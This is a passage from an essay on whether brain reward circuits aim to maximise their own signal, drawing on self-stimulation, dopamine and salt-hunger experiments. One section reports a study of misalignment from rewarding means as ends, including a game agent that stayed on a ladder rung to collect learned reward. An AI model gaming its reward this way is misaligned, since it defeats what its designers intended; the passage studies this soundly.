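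The learning machinery uses the sugar circuit's signal to strengthen whatever the child was just doing. This helped her ancestors when they had just been getting food that their bodies needed. So the signal means something like "that was nourishing", and the electrode makes it false, much as a falling branch might make beavers dive when there is no danger. Millikan also held that simple signals often describe and direct at once. The beaver's slap means both that there is danger and that the others should dive. A reward signal would similarly mean both that this was food and that the child should get more of it. If so, the circuit has something like the goal of getting food.

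Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) instead defines desire in terms of learning. A desire for something is an internal state that makes that thing reinforcing. Hunger is a desire for food because a hungry animal that gets food becomes more likely to repeat what it did to get it. This definition doesn't settle whether the desire is for the food or for something the food causes, such as the reward circuit's activation. We naturally say that food reinforces the behaviour, which seems to favour the detected-condition reading. But food does so only by way of taste buds and the reward circuit, and a defender of the signal reading will say that the circuit's activation is the real reinforcer.

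Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) argues that to want something for its own sake is to have a representation of it that drives your brain's reward signal. A father wants his daughter to be happy if representing her as happy contributes to that signal. He wants her happiness, and the signal only makes his representation of it count as a desire. An electrode in the reward circuit produces the signal without representing anything as true, so on this account it doesn't satisfy any desire. A woman who refuses the electrode isn't passing up what she really wants. But if she tried it, and the thought of pressing its button came to drive her reward signal, she would want the button pressed.

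Schroeder's theory is about what people want, so it is compatible with the claim that the circuit itself has no objective. The detected-condition reading requires the signal to have its own standard of correctness, which Millikan's theory provides.

A drawback of the selected-effects account is that a trait's function depends entirely on its history. *Rethinking Biological Functions* describes the common objection that a helpful new trait in a bacterium has no function until selection has favoured it over generations, even though it already helps the bacterium survive. Similarly, if lightning struck a swamp and by chance assembled an exact copy of the woman, the copy's sugar circuit would have no function, and an electrode in it couldn't cause a false alarm. Some philosophers instead define a function as a contribution to a system's goals. That would avoid the problem, but we couldn't use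 this definition to find out what the circuit's goal is, because we would have to know the goal first.

I think the dependence on history is tolerable here, because real reward circuits have a long history of selection and the swamp copy is hard for everybody to judge.

### Sweetness, sugar, energy or offspring

A harder objection is that the same history of selection fits several descriptions of what the circuit detects. The ripe fruit our ancestors ate was sweet and contained sugar, which gave them energy and so helped them leave descendants. Philosophers usually illustrate this problem with frogs, which snap at small, dark, moving things. Jerry Fodor argued that we can't tell from selection whether the frog's brain represents flies or small dark things, because where frogs evolved, snapping at one generally meant snapping at the other.

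The candidates give different verdicts on modern cases. Suppose that in each of these cases the circuit fires.

| What the signal is about | Calorie-free sweetener | Lollipop just after a large meal | Electrical stimulation of the taste buds | Electrode in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The circuit's own activation | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A signal from the taste buds | Correct | Correct | Correct | False alarm |
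| Something sweet on the tongue | Correct | Correct | False alarm | False alarm |
| Sugar | False alarm | Correct | False alarm | False alarm |
| Energy that the body needs | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm |

Millikan's reply favours energy over sweetness, because sweetness without energy provides no nourishment and so can't explain why learning from the signal helped. She can also reject descendants as the answer. Every trait that selection has preserved helped to produce descendants, so citing that effect doesn't explain what this circuit in particular contributed.

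Karen Neander thought we should look instead at what the detector itself can respond to. A physiologist who examined a frog that snaps at a pellet might find nothing wrong with its eyes or brain. By the same reasoning, a child's sugar circuit responds correctly when she drinks a diet cola, because it detects sweetness and the cola is sweet.

In 2008 Ivan de Araujo and colleagues found that mice that couldn't taste sweetness still learned to prefer sugar water, apparently because of its calories. So a mouse's reward system as a whole responds to energy as well as to taste. This makes Millikan's answer more plausible for the whole system than for the taste circuit alone, but it doesn't settle her dispute with Neander, which is partly about what should count as a mistake.

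Daniel Dennett advised against looking for a precise answer, because there may be no fact about exactly what a frog's brain represents. That advice is reasonable in the case of the woman and the surgeon, because the electrode causes a false alarm under every reading in the table except the first. Defenders of the detected-condition reading only have to rule out activation to explain her refusal, without choosing between sugar and energy.

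### Whether activation could be what the circuit is for

A reward circuit has to fire to train people to eat fruit, just as a heart has to contract to pump blood. But there is good evidence that the circuit's function is not to fire as much as possible, just as the heart's function is not to contract as much as possible.

In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, an agent gains fitness only by eating, but it can't eat while it is thirsty. Food and water are in different corners of a grid. Of the 3,240 reward functions they tried, the best ones penalised thirst, although drinking added nothing to fitness directly. The best penalty was small (0.04). Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst for far longer, but it ate too little. Selection in this world would favour a moderate reward for water and remove a stronger one.

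The sugar circuit's dependence on hunger, which already counted against Turner's lollipop argument, supports the same conclusion. That dependence makes sense if the circuit evolved to get food the body needs.

A defender of the signal reading could reply that perhaps the circuit only delivers reward, and it is the learning machinery whose function is to maximise it. Ancestors who were better at finding reward were usually better fed, so selection could have favoured reward-seeking brains.

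Learning within a lifetime strengthens this reply, because it is also a kind of selection. A child keeps reaching for lollipops because doing so has brought reward, so we could say that the habit is for getting reward. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives some support to the idea that learning can produce goals. He argues that reinforcement learning creates genuine agents, while supervised learning, which trains a system on correct answers, doesn't. Both kinds of system meet Dretske's criteria for agency because they learn to respond selectively to their inputs, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to the instrumental value of an output, meaning what it leads to later. So it is natural to ask what a child's learned actions are for, and reward is an obvious candidate.

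Selection favoured seeking reward only because reward led to food. Elliott Sober described a toy that sorts balls by letting the small ones fall through holes. If all the smallest balls are green, green balls end up at the bottom, but the toy selected them for being small. Reward and food went together for our ancestors as green and small do in the toy. An ancestor who got food without reward on some occasion would still have been fed, while one who got reward without food would have gone hungry and learned a useless habit.

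The answer works less well for habits learned within a lifetime. A child's habit would grow stronger if it brought reward without food, but not if it brought food without reward. By Sober's test, then, her learning selects habits for producing reward, while evolution selected the circuit for getting her fed. This is probably the best case for the signal reading that a theory of functions can offer. It doesn't establish maximisation, because a habit can survive by bringing some reward, even if it doesn't bring the most available. It also applies only to the child's learned habits, not to the circuit, whose function comes from evolution.

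The history that produced the woman's circuit and the history that produced her habits therefore support different standards. Defenders of the detected-condition reading need a reason to judge her by the circuit's history instead of the habits' history. Even if the electrode counts as a false alarm, that doesn't imply she'll ignore it once she has tried it.

### When a reward treats means as ends

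If reward circuits reward food and play because these once led to descendants, they treat means as ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how badly this can turn out for an agent that actually maximises its reward.

The example has three situations, which we can picture as a hunter's life. She spends most of her time in camp, where each day has a true worth of 0. Occasionally she finds tracks. Following them for a day uses 1 unit of energy but leads to a kill worth a large amount, M. She then goes back to camp and starts looking again.

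Suppose a hunter needs an average of 98 days in camp to find tracks, and a kill is worth 100 units. A full cycle takes 100 days and brings her 100 − 1 = 99 units, or 0.99 a day. Now suppose she also gets an innate reward of 5 for being on the tracks, because tracks lead to food, while her other rewards remain correct.

| What she does | Innate reward per day | True worth per day |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the tracks to the kill and starts again | 1.05 | 0.99 |
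| Finds tracks and stays on them for ever | 5 | −1 |

An agent that perfectly maximised the innate reward would stay on the tracks and starve, which is the worst possible outcome in this world. Marklund and colleagues prove that rewarding the means by mixing in any fixed share of a situation's future value, however small, leads the agent to the worst outcome if the kill is valuable enough and the tracks are rare enough.

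They identify two conditions that make a world dangerous in this way. The best situations must be hard to return to often, and other situations must look very rewarding, yield little and be easy to stay in. They also describe a real case from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. Its reward function, learned from human feedback, rewarded progress up the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

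The proof covers only the three-situation example, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition of mixing means with ends is probably too strict for real environments. They mention innate desires for food and play only in passing. Their result also assumes an agent that finds the best policy for its reward, so it can't show whether animals do anything similar.

A reward for finding tracks could help a hunter who learns slowly and gets bored or hungry, but kill one who maximises it perfectly by seeking tracks instead of food. This is another reason to think that evolved rewards depend on how animals actually respond to them. Hunger and fullness offer some protection, because they make it hard to collect the same reward over and over. The sugar circuit stops producing reward once a child has eaten enough, so she can't keep its signal at the maximum for long. An electrode placed downstream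 of the point where hunger acts would remove that protection.

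## Animals that can stimulate their own reward circuits

Since the 1950s, neuroscientists have implanted electrodes or optical fibres in animals' brains and connected them to levers, so that the animals can trigger their own reward signals. This is roughly what the surgeon offers the woman, except that the animals can't learn about the operation beforehand or refuse it. We therefore learn much more from these experiments about what happens after the first press than about whether anyone would choose to make one.

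On all four readings of the circuit's objective, a reward signal strengthens whatever came just before it, so we should expect an animal that hits the lever by accident to start hitting it on purpose. The readings differ mainly in how they describe the results.

| Reading | An animal that presses all day | An animal that chooses food over a stronger signal |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Has learned the circuit's goal | Is inner misaligned with its circuit |
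| Behaviour | Does what the circuit tends to produce when there is a lever | Does what the circuit tends to produce when there is also food |
| Detected-condition | Has learned from a false alarm | Gets what the circuit is for |
| No-objective | Has learned to press | Has learned to prefer food |

We can't predict from any of the readings alone how an animal will choose when it can stimulate its own reward circuits. The signal reading yields a prediction only if we also assume that animals come to want the signal itself. Such an animal should choose whichever option gives it more signal. If the signal only trains the animal, its choices should also depend on what else it has learned to want, so it won't always choose the stronger signal.

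### Rats with electrodes

James Olds discovered self-stimulation by accident. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, recounts that a rat kept returning to the place where Olds had stimulated its brain. When Olds stimulated the rat somewhere else, it started going there instead, so the original place wasn't what attracted it.

In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) let 15 rats press a lever for a brief pulse of current, and compared how often each rat pressed with the current on and off. One rat with an electrode in the septal area, a region near the middle of the forebrain, averaged about 742 presses an hour with the current on and almost none with it off. The effect depended heavily on the electrode's position. According to Coggle's *health olds milner 1954*, a set of student notes on the paper, stimulation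 was rewarding in only 7 of the 15 rats. In a later survey of 76 electrode sites, rats stimulated themselves at 36, avoided stimulation at 11 and did neither at the other 29.

The most famous figures come from the brain sites where stimulation was most effective. Macmillan's textbook caption *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain* reports that some of Olds's rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour. Popular retellings attribute this behaviour to rats in general. A teaching sheet from ENS Lyon, a French university, describes a rat that discovers the lever and no longer takes time even to eat. In other versions, the rats press until they die.

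Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy found in 1965 that some rats would starve themselves for brain stimulation, but under special conditions. The rats could get food for only one hour a day, by pressing a lever. The researchers then added a second lever that delivered stimulation during the same hour. Rats with electrodes in the septal area still ate enough, but some with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent too much of the hour on stimulation to eat enough. A year earlier, Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer had given rats food, water and stimulation around the clock. Those rats stimulated themselves a great deal, but they also ate and slept.

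Some rats will choose stimulation over food they need if the electrode is in the right place and both are available only during the same short period. This is a poor way to maximise the signal over a lifetime, because a rat that starves to death gets no more stimulation. Ring and Orseau's ideal reward-seeker would stop to eat. The rats may still be seeking the signal but planning badly, unaware that they are starving. In that case, a strong habit could explain their behaviour just as well as a goal.

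A rat that pressed the lever eagerly yesterday often won't start today until the experimenter gives it a few free pulses. This also counts against the idea that the rats have a lasting goal of stimulation, because we'd expect a rat that remembered stimulation as what it wanted most to run straight to the lever. Each pulse seems to create some of the motivation for the next press.

### Mice that press through electric shocks

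An electrode excites many kinds of nerve fibre near its tip. Researchers can be more selective by giving particular neurons a gene that makes them respond to light, then delivering the light through an implanted optical fibre. Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues used this method on dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a small region of the midbrain, in *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction* (2015). These neurons come later in the causal chain than the sugar circuit, and their firing resembles a prediction error more than a reward.

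The mice could earn up to 80 bouts of stimulation in a two-hour session, and they soon reached the limit within the first hour. Control mice whose dopamine neurons didn't respond to light pressed rarely, pressed less as the days went by, and didn't distinguish the working lever from a dummy. The stimulated mice therefore weren't pressing just because they liked pressing levers or seeing the cue light that came with the stimulation.

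After about two weeks, the researchers paired every third stimulation with a mild foot shock and gave a new cue before each shock. They tested other mice in the same way with cocaine and with sugar water. In the table, mice that "carried on" cut their intake by less than 20 per cent, and mice that "stopped" cut it by more than 80 per cent.

| Reward | Mice | Carried on | Stopped | In between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
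| Light stimulation | 34 | 23 | 10 | 1 |
| Cocaine | 22 | 5 | 16 | 1 |
| Sugar water | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 |

Pascoli and colleagues deliberately chose a shock strong enough to stop mice from pressing for sugar, and the mice in the sugar group had as much food as they wanted. The last row therefore doesn't show that a hungry mouse would prefer stimulation to food.

In a second study of light stimulation, *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction*, Pascoli (2018) again found that only some mice persisted. About 60 per cent carried on and 40 per cent quickly stopped, according to a University of Geneva press release, *Drugs of abuse* (2018). Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), at a separate laboratory, found lower rates with a similar test in *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*. Before the researchers altered the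 activity of any other brain region, 6 of 20 mice persisted in one group, 6 of 20 in another and 12 of 24 in a third. The two laboratories trained and classified mice differently, so it's hard to say how much of the difference in rates reflects the mice themselves.

Both laboratories checked the obvious explanations for why some mice persist, but the persistent mice were no less sensitive to pain and worked no harder for stimulation when there were no shocks. In the 2018 study, Pascoli found that persistent mice differed from those that stopped in the connections from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in decisions, to the dorsal striatum. Strengthening these connections in mice that had stopped made them press through the shocks, and weakening them in persistent mice had the opposite effect. So whether a mouse carries on or stops under the same kind of stimulation can depend on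 connections elsewhere in its brain.

This still doesn't refute the claim that the mice want the signal. A shock may produce a negative signal of its own, so a mouse that wanted the highest total could carry on or stop, depending on how bad the shock was. Measuring the signal would help show whether animals choose the option that gives them more of it.

### Sweet water, company and fat

A rat with a single lever can't do much in its cage except press it. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) gave rats two levers. One delivered cocaine into a vein, and the other gave them 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Cocaine raises dopamine by blocking its reabsorption, so, like the light, it produces the signal without the conditions that naturally cause it. Each day the rats sampled both levers and then chose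 between them eight times, ten minutes apart. The rats weren't short of food or water, and 94 per cent of them preferred the sweet water.

The researchers tried to reverse this result by raising the dose of cocaine sixfold, to half the dose that causes convulsions, but the rats still chose sweet water. Delaying the sweet water by up to 18 seconds had only a small effect. When both rewards required eight presses instead of two, the preference for sweet water grew stronger. Another 11 rats first had cocaine for six hours a day over 18 days, and their daily intake rose to about three and a half times its starting level. After ten days of choosing between the two rewards, none of them preferred cocaine.

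Lenoir and colleagues pooled earlier measurements and found that cocaine raised dopamine in the ventral striatum far more than sweet water did. If the rats had been choosing whichever option raised dopamine more, they should have chosen cocaine. But the researchers point out that dopamine level may be a poor measure of the whole reward. Neurons may respond less to dopamine after a very large surge, sweetness may act strongly through the brain's opioid signals, and cocaine also activates stress circuits.

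Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues (2010), in *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, reviewed five years of the same laboratory's experiments and found that only 16 of 184 rats preferred cocaine. They also found a good reason not to measure preference by the number of presses. When 29 rats worked for one reward at a time, and each reward required more presses than the last, they would make about twice as many presses for a dose of cocaine as for sweet water. But only 5 of them preferred cocaine when they had to choose between the two. Cocaine makes rats more active, and the extra pressing disappeared when the researchers added a ten-minute break after each reward. Thousands of presses for brain stimulation may likewise be weaker evidence of preference than they seem.

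Critics have shown how much these results depend on the set-up. *Assessing behavioral reallocation after acute environmental manipulations* (2025) describes experiments in which changing the dose, the work required or the delay shifted rats' choices towards the drug. Cantin and colleagues also found that their rats chose sweet water and cocaine equally often when the water required about eight times as many presses. Monkeys can also behave very differently from rats. *Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration* describes an experiment in which rhesus monkeys chose cocaine over food almost every time for eight days, although they lost 6 to 10 per cent of their body weight.

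In 2018 Marco Venniro and colleagues let rats choose between a drug (methamphetamine or heroin) and a short time with another rat. The rats nearly always chose company, regardless of their sex, the drug or the dose, and even if they had scored highly on a test for addiction. As with the preference for sweet water, the researchers could weaken this preference by changing the terms of the choice, in this case by delaying the company or punishing the rats for choosing it.

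These experiments are better evidence against a simple preference for the strongest dopamine signal than for the detected-condition reading. A rat that chooses company might be choosing a real reward over a substitute, but saccharin is also a substitute if the sugar circuit's function is to get energy to a body that needs it. Lenoir and colleagues' rats also preferred sugar water to cocaine, but they weren't short of calories.

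Pascoli, Python and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test in *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards*. They measured dopamine in mice as they learned about two rewards. One was a drop of tasty fat solution, and the other was light stimulation of their dopamine neurons or, for some mice, cocaine. Once the mice knew the task, the fat, now expected, produced little dopamine when delivered, but the stimulation still produced a large response. The researchers then let the mice choose between the two rewards.

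| Alternative to the fat | Mice | Favoured fat | No clear preference | Favoured the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short stimulation (2 bursts) | 68 | 27 | 28 | 13 |
| Long stimulation (30 bursts) | 27 | 6 | 0 | 21 |
| Long stimulation with a risk of shock | 27 | 18 | 0 | 9 |
| Cocaine | 49 | 22 | 0 | 27 |

The strength of the signal matters, since many mice that had turned down short stimulation chose long stimulation. But short stimulation produced much more dopamine at delivery than the fat did, yet twice as many mice preferred the fat as preferred the stimulation. The risk of shock made two-thirds of one group switch from stimulation to fat, although it didn't change how much dopamine the stimulation released. At least 500 more trials over a month didn't make short stimulation more attractive. This counts against a popular theory of addiction, in which a surprise that never fades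 should keep raising the value of whatever predicts it.

The dopamine response at delivery didn't predict which mice would choose stimulation. The response to the cue that announced each reward was a better predictor. In the first experiment, the difference in cue responses correlated with later choices at about 0.55. If the cue response reflects learned value, this partly supports Collman's idea that people do what feels most rewarding in the moment, though a correlation of this size leaves much of the variation in choices unexplained.

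About 55 per cent of these mice favoured cocaine over fat, which is another reason not to rely too much on the 94 per cent figure. The species, dose, food and timing all differed from those in Lenoir and colleagues' experiment, and any of them could have affected the result.

### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has argued since the late 1980s that people confuse "liking" with "wanting" when they assume, as they often do, that a rat that presses a lever thousands of times must be enjoying itself. Liking is the pleasure of getting a reward. Wanting is the pull that a reward and its cues exert on an animal, which can happen without any pleasure or conscious desire. The two usually occur together, but Berridge thinks they depend on different brain systems, and that dopamine mainly produces wanting. Earlier descriptions of the research emphasised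 pleasure. Norgren writes that Olds and Milner "brought pleasure into the brain", and for years many people called the sites they had found pleasure centres.

Berridge measures liking by facial reactions. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. In the 1990s, he and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' striatum. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they licked their lips as much as ever when the researchers put sugar in their mouths. Mice with unusually high dopamine ran more eagerly towards sweet food than normal mice did, but gave no more signs of enjoying it.

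An experiment that Berridge and Valenstein published in 1991 comes even closer to self-stimulation. They stimulated the hypothalamus of rats with electrodes, which made the rats eat greedily. If the current worked by making food taste better, the rats should have licked their lips more when given sugar. They didn't, and some of their reactions became more like those to a bitter taste.

The facial test measures a reaction to taste, so it might miss other kinds of pleasure that don't show on an animal's face. But it gives good reason to doubt that heavy pressing proves enjoyment. A rat might press because each pulse makes the lever more attractive, even if the pulses produce little feeling or are slightly unpleasant.

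A rat hooked on stimulation may get little pleasure from it, which is another reason not to equate hedonism with wanting reward signals, as Turner did in the 2022 exchange.

Stimulating an animal's brain can also make it want something outside the brain. In 2014 Mike Robinson, Shelley Warlow and Berridge let rats earn two identical sugar rewards, one of which came with stimulation of the central amygdala by light. The rats pursued that one and ignored the other, but they wouldn't work for the stimulation alone. In a later experiment, Berridge's group paired similar stimulation with touching a rod that gave electric shocks, and rats kept going back to touch it. In the first experiment, at least, the stimulation greatly changed the rats' behaviour without their coming to want it for its own sake.

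### Whether the animal wants the signal itself

Self-stimulation experiments give very strong evidence that the reward signal reinforces behaviour. Animals learn to press the lever that produces it, ignore the one that doesn't, and mostly fail to learn if the relevant neurons can't respond. Dudman reports in *Dissociable contributions of phasic dopamine activity to reward and prediction* that stimulating dopamine neurons at the time of a reward can be enough to create and maintain reward-seeking, but the same stimulation didn't substitute for the cue that predicts the reward. This is roughly what we'd expect if the signal mainly teaches an animal which actions to repeat.

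Some results do look more like the pursuit of a goal. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, changed the number of presses required for each stimulation, and their mice adjusted their rate of pressing. The researchers suggest that the mice were controlling how often stimulation arrived. This is evidence that stimulation matters to the mice as an outcome, but controlling its rate isn't the same as maximising it. Ilango, Kesner and colleagues (2014), in *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons*, found that mice quickly pressed less once stimulation stopped. A planner would do this, but so would a model-free learner after a few presses without stimulation.

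Mice could in principle come to want the stimulation itself, because they can notice when their brains are being stimulated. In *Optoception*, mice used light stimulation of their brains as a cue for which action to take, even when the stimulation wasn't rewarding. But the lever and the cue light come earlier and are easy to notice, so on Byrnes's account they are more likely to get the credit for the reward. In a 2015 study by Pascoli and colleagues, mice pressed the lever vigorously after a month's break, although it now produced only the cue light.

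A better test would make stimulation unpleasant somewhere away from the lever, then return the animal to the lever with the current off. If it pressed less from the start, it would be acting on what it expected the lever to bring, whereas if it pressed as before, the pressing would be a habit. Researchers still disagree about which better describes compulsive drug use. In *The transition to compulsion in addiction*, Lüscher and his co-authors interpret the light-stimulation experiments as support for a goal-directed account and contrast them with other studies that suggest habit.

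If a rat passed this test, we would know that it had learned to want the stimulation, or at least some noticeable effect of it, after researchers had given it an electrode and many chances to use it. Byrnes's planner would also come to want the button under those conditions, despite not wanting it beforehand. The rat's new desire would show what its reward circuit can train it to want, but not that the circuit had encoded a goal of activating itself all along.

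## Experiments on dopamine and salt hunger: whether there is one signal to maximise

Anyone who says that a reward circuit's goal is to maximise its signal has to say which signal. The surgeon would need to know this too, because an electrode could increase at least three things. One is the innate response to sugar, pain or warmth in the hypothalamus and brainstem, where Turner's sugar circuit would be. Another is the dopamine response, which most experimenters measure. A third is felt pleasure, which is presumably what a hedonist cares about.

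Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking separates pleasure from dopamine, so an electrode could greatly increase one and have little effect on the other.

The innate responses are hard to treat as one signal, and more activity isn't always better. *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015) describes experiments on mouse neurons that drive hunger and others that drive thirst. Mice learned to avoid places where researchers had switched on the hunger neurons, and to prefer places where researchers had silenced them. If such a circuit's goal were to maximise its own activity, the goal of the hunger neurons would be starvation. Someone who thinks these circuits maximise a signal can reasonably reply that the reward is the drop in activity, but they have to look at what mice learn to repeat before deciding whether a rise or a fall counts as more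 reward.

### Why more dopamine isn't the same as more reward

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that the firing of monkeys' dopamine neurons closely resembles the prediction error δ. If dopamine signals prediction error, someone who wanted the strongest dopamine responses would make different choices from someone who wanted the most reward.

Suppose a child chooses a sweet three times. Each time, she can have her usual lollipop, worth 10 units of reward, or a sweet she has never tried, worth 8. Her learning rate is one half, and she expects no reward from an unfamiliar sweet.

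| Trial | Lollipop: reward | Lollipop: error at the lick | New sweet: reward | New sweet: error at the lick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 10 | 2.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 30 | 17.5 | 24 | 24 |

She gets more reward from the lollipops, but more prediction error from the new sweets.

The table leaves out any surprise before the lick, such as the positive error when a familiar lollipop comes into view. This matters because if her expectations never changed, the two goals would favour the same choices. The prediction error would then equal the reward plus a shaping term of the kind Ng, Harada and Russell studied, which does not change the optimal policies.

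But her expectations do change. Suppose she gets one lollipop a day and gradually learns to expect the 10 units of reward it gives her. Her daily prediction errors are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, which never add up to more than 20, while her total reward grows by 10 every day. She could get much more prediction error from the same lollipops only if her expectations kept falling again.

Where the surgeon puts the electrode therefore matters a lot. The woman could learn to expect the reward from an electrode in the sugar circuit, so her dopamine response to it should fade. An electrode in the dopamine neurons would bypass her expectations, as direct stimulation did in Pascoli and colleagues' mice. The signal reading doesn't specify which electrode she is supposed to want.

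### Challenges to prediction error

Several experiments since 2022 have challenged parts of the 1997 theory. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues (2022) proposed that dopamine helps animals learn the causes of important events by looking back for what preceded them, rather than by constantly predicting what will come next. They gave mice drops of sugar water at random times, without any cue. The dopamine response to each drop grew over time. If dopamine signalled prediction error, the response should have stayed the same or shrunk slightly as the mice came to expect sugar in that place.

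Lechen Qian and colleagues (2025) defended prediction error with another experiment. They taught mice that a smell preceded a reward, then gave extra rewards between trials. The dopamine response to the smell fell when the extra rewards came without warning, but not when they had their own cue. Jeong and colleagues' model couldn't explain this pattern, but a prediction-error model could, as long as it represented the time between trials in a suitable way. This supports the older theory, though theorists can fit a lot of data if they are free to choose how an animal divides its experience into situations.

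Luke Coddington, Sarah Lindo and Joshua Dudman (2023) recorded the face and body movements of mice that were learning that a cue meant sweet water. The size of a mouse's early dopamine responses was related to how its behaviour developed, but not to how its brain came to value the cue. When the researchers altered dopamine by amounts similar to natural responses, the effects fitted a model in which dopamine sets how fast an animal learns from its actions, not one in which dopamine is the error it learns from. If they are right, trying to maximise dopamine would be like trying to maximise a learning rate, which engineers don't usually treat as a goal.

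Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) found a dopamine signal that doesn't depend on reward. Their mice heard sounds and had to go left or right. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine followed the mouse's movement and was greater when the movement was less predictable. We can think of this signal as 1 minus the probability of the action. If a mouse goes left after a particular sound 60 per cent of the time, the signal when it goes left is 0.4, falling to 0.05 once it goes left 95 per cent of the time.

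This signal strengthens whatever the mouse has been repeating. It can help turn a choice that is already rewarded into a stable habit, but a mouse can't learn from it which choice is rewarded. A mouse that wanted as much of this signal as possible would have to keep doing things it doesn't usually do.

Even dopamine signals about ordinary rewards differ from one another. James Grove and colleagues (2022) found that some dopamine neurons in thirsty mice track the body's water level, which changes tens of minutes after a drink, while others respond to nutrients in the gut. Mice learned to prefer one fluid to another solely because it rehydrated them better, but not when the researchers silenced their dopamine neurons after the drink.

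### Whether a single number survives

Prediction error is still a good summary of what many dopamine neurons do, but these results make it hard to believe that dopamine as a whole carries one number. An animal that is both hungry and thirsty must still choose between food and water, but its brain could compare them without a single reward signal. Beren Millidge and colleagues (2024) proposed that the brain learns separate values for food and water, and weights them by current need when it chooses. They reanalysed recordings from one monkey and found that some dopamine neurons responded more to cues for food and others to cues for drink. One monkey isn't much evidence, but the model shows that comparing rewards doesn't require adding them up as they arrive.

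Byrnes takes an intermediate position in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024, updated 2026). He gives a central role to one signal, valence, which determines whether an animal carries out the action it is thinking of. He estimates that perhaps 20 per cent of the extended striatum in rodents, a group of structures that includes part of the amygdala, predicts valence. Hundreds of other predictors, for things like salivation and nausea, share a much smaller area. If he is right, the brain has one main signal but also learns from many others.

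Turner had already told Collman that several signals wouldn't rule out inner misalignment, and he is right that having more than one doesn't by itself refute him. Suppose a surgeon could set every reward signal in the woman's brain to its best level at once. She would then score higher than in any ordinary life, however we weighted the signals, so the signal reading would still imply that she should accept the operation.

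If the electrode stimulates only one circuit, whether it gives her a higher total depends on how much weight each signal has. Suppose the electrode would give her 100 units of signal from sugar and none from company, while her present life gives her 10 from sugar and 20 from company. The electrode gives her the higher total unless a unit from company counts for more than 4.5 times as much as a unit from sugar. If we inferred the weights from her choices, refusing the electrode would only show that company counts for more than that, and she could never be misaligned. Calling her misaligned therefore requires another way to find the weights, which none of these experiments provides.

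### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

All the learning rules so far assume that an animal learns what is rewarding by getting the reward. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this assumption with salt. Rats normally dislike very salty water but like it when they are short of sodium. Laboratory rats eat plenty of salt, so they have presumably never felt this hunger before researchers induce it.

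Robinson and Berridge put small tubes into the mouths of 12 rats. From time to time a metal lever came out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and then the tube squirted in water three times as salty as the sea. The rats couldn't avoid the squirt, and pressing the lever did nothing. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before a squirt of sugar water. A third lever predicted nothing.

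The rats quickly learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall. After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the effects of severe sodium loss. The next day they presented the levers again, without any squirts.

The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within a few seconds they sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. All of them stayed within 8 centimetres of it afterwards. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. More than 80 per cent also licked their lips or paws, as rats do when something tastes good. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever and the third lever hardly changed, so the drugs hadn't simply made them more excitable.

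The researchers waited until after these tests to squirt salt water into the rats' mouths again. The rats now reacted as if they liked it, but this didn't make the lever any more attractive. A few days later, when their sodium levels were back to normal, the rats lost much of their interest in the lever, although they hadn't tasted such salty water since the day of the test.

The experiment was small, but the change was large and it appeared in essentially every rat. The control levers are also reassuring.

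### Why past rewards can't explain it

Suppose a squirt of salt water is worth −10 to a healthy rat. After 50 pairings, a model-free learner values the lever at about −10. The injection doesn't change that number, so the learner should avoid the lever the next time it appears. If the squirts resumed and were now worth +10, a learning rate of one half would raise the value to 0 after one squirt and 5 after two. But the rats approached the lever before they'd had any squirts in their new state.

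Planning doesn't help a rat that knows about reward only from experience. The rat could predict that salt will follow the lever, but it would remember salt as disgusting. Its value function could also depend on its bodily state, but the rat has never been short of salt before, so it has nothing to base an estimate on.

In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), Byrnes concluded that the result rules out any reinforcement learner that learns about its reward function only from past rewards. A planner that could run its true reward function on an imagined taste of salt would pass the test. Byrnes thought this was unrealistic for a brain, because the real function depends on thousands of pain receptors, many hormones and calculations across several brain regions. He has since replaced the post because of other mistakes in it.

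He has also become more open to the idea that experience explains the rats' behaviour. They may have been slightly short of salt now and then, and their ordinary feed probably tasted slightly salty. If so, they could have weakly learned that salt is good when they need it, and extended this to much saltier water.

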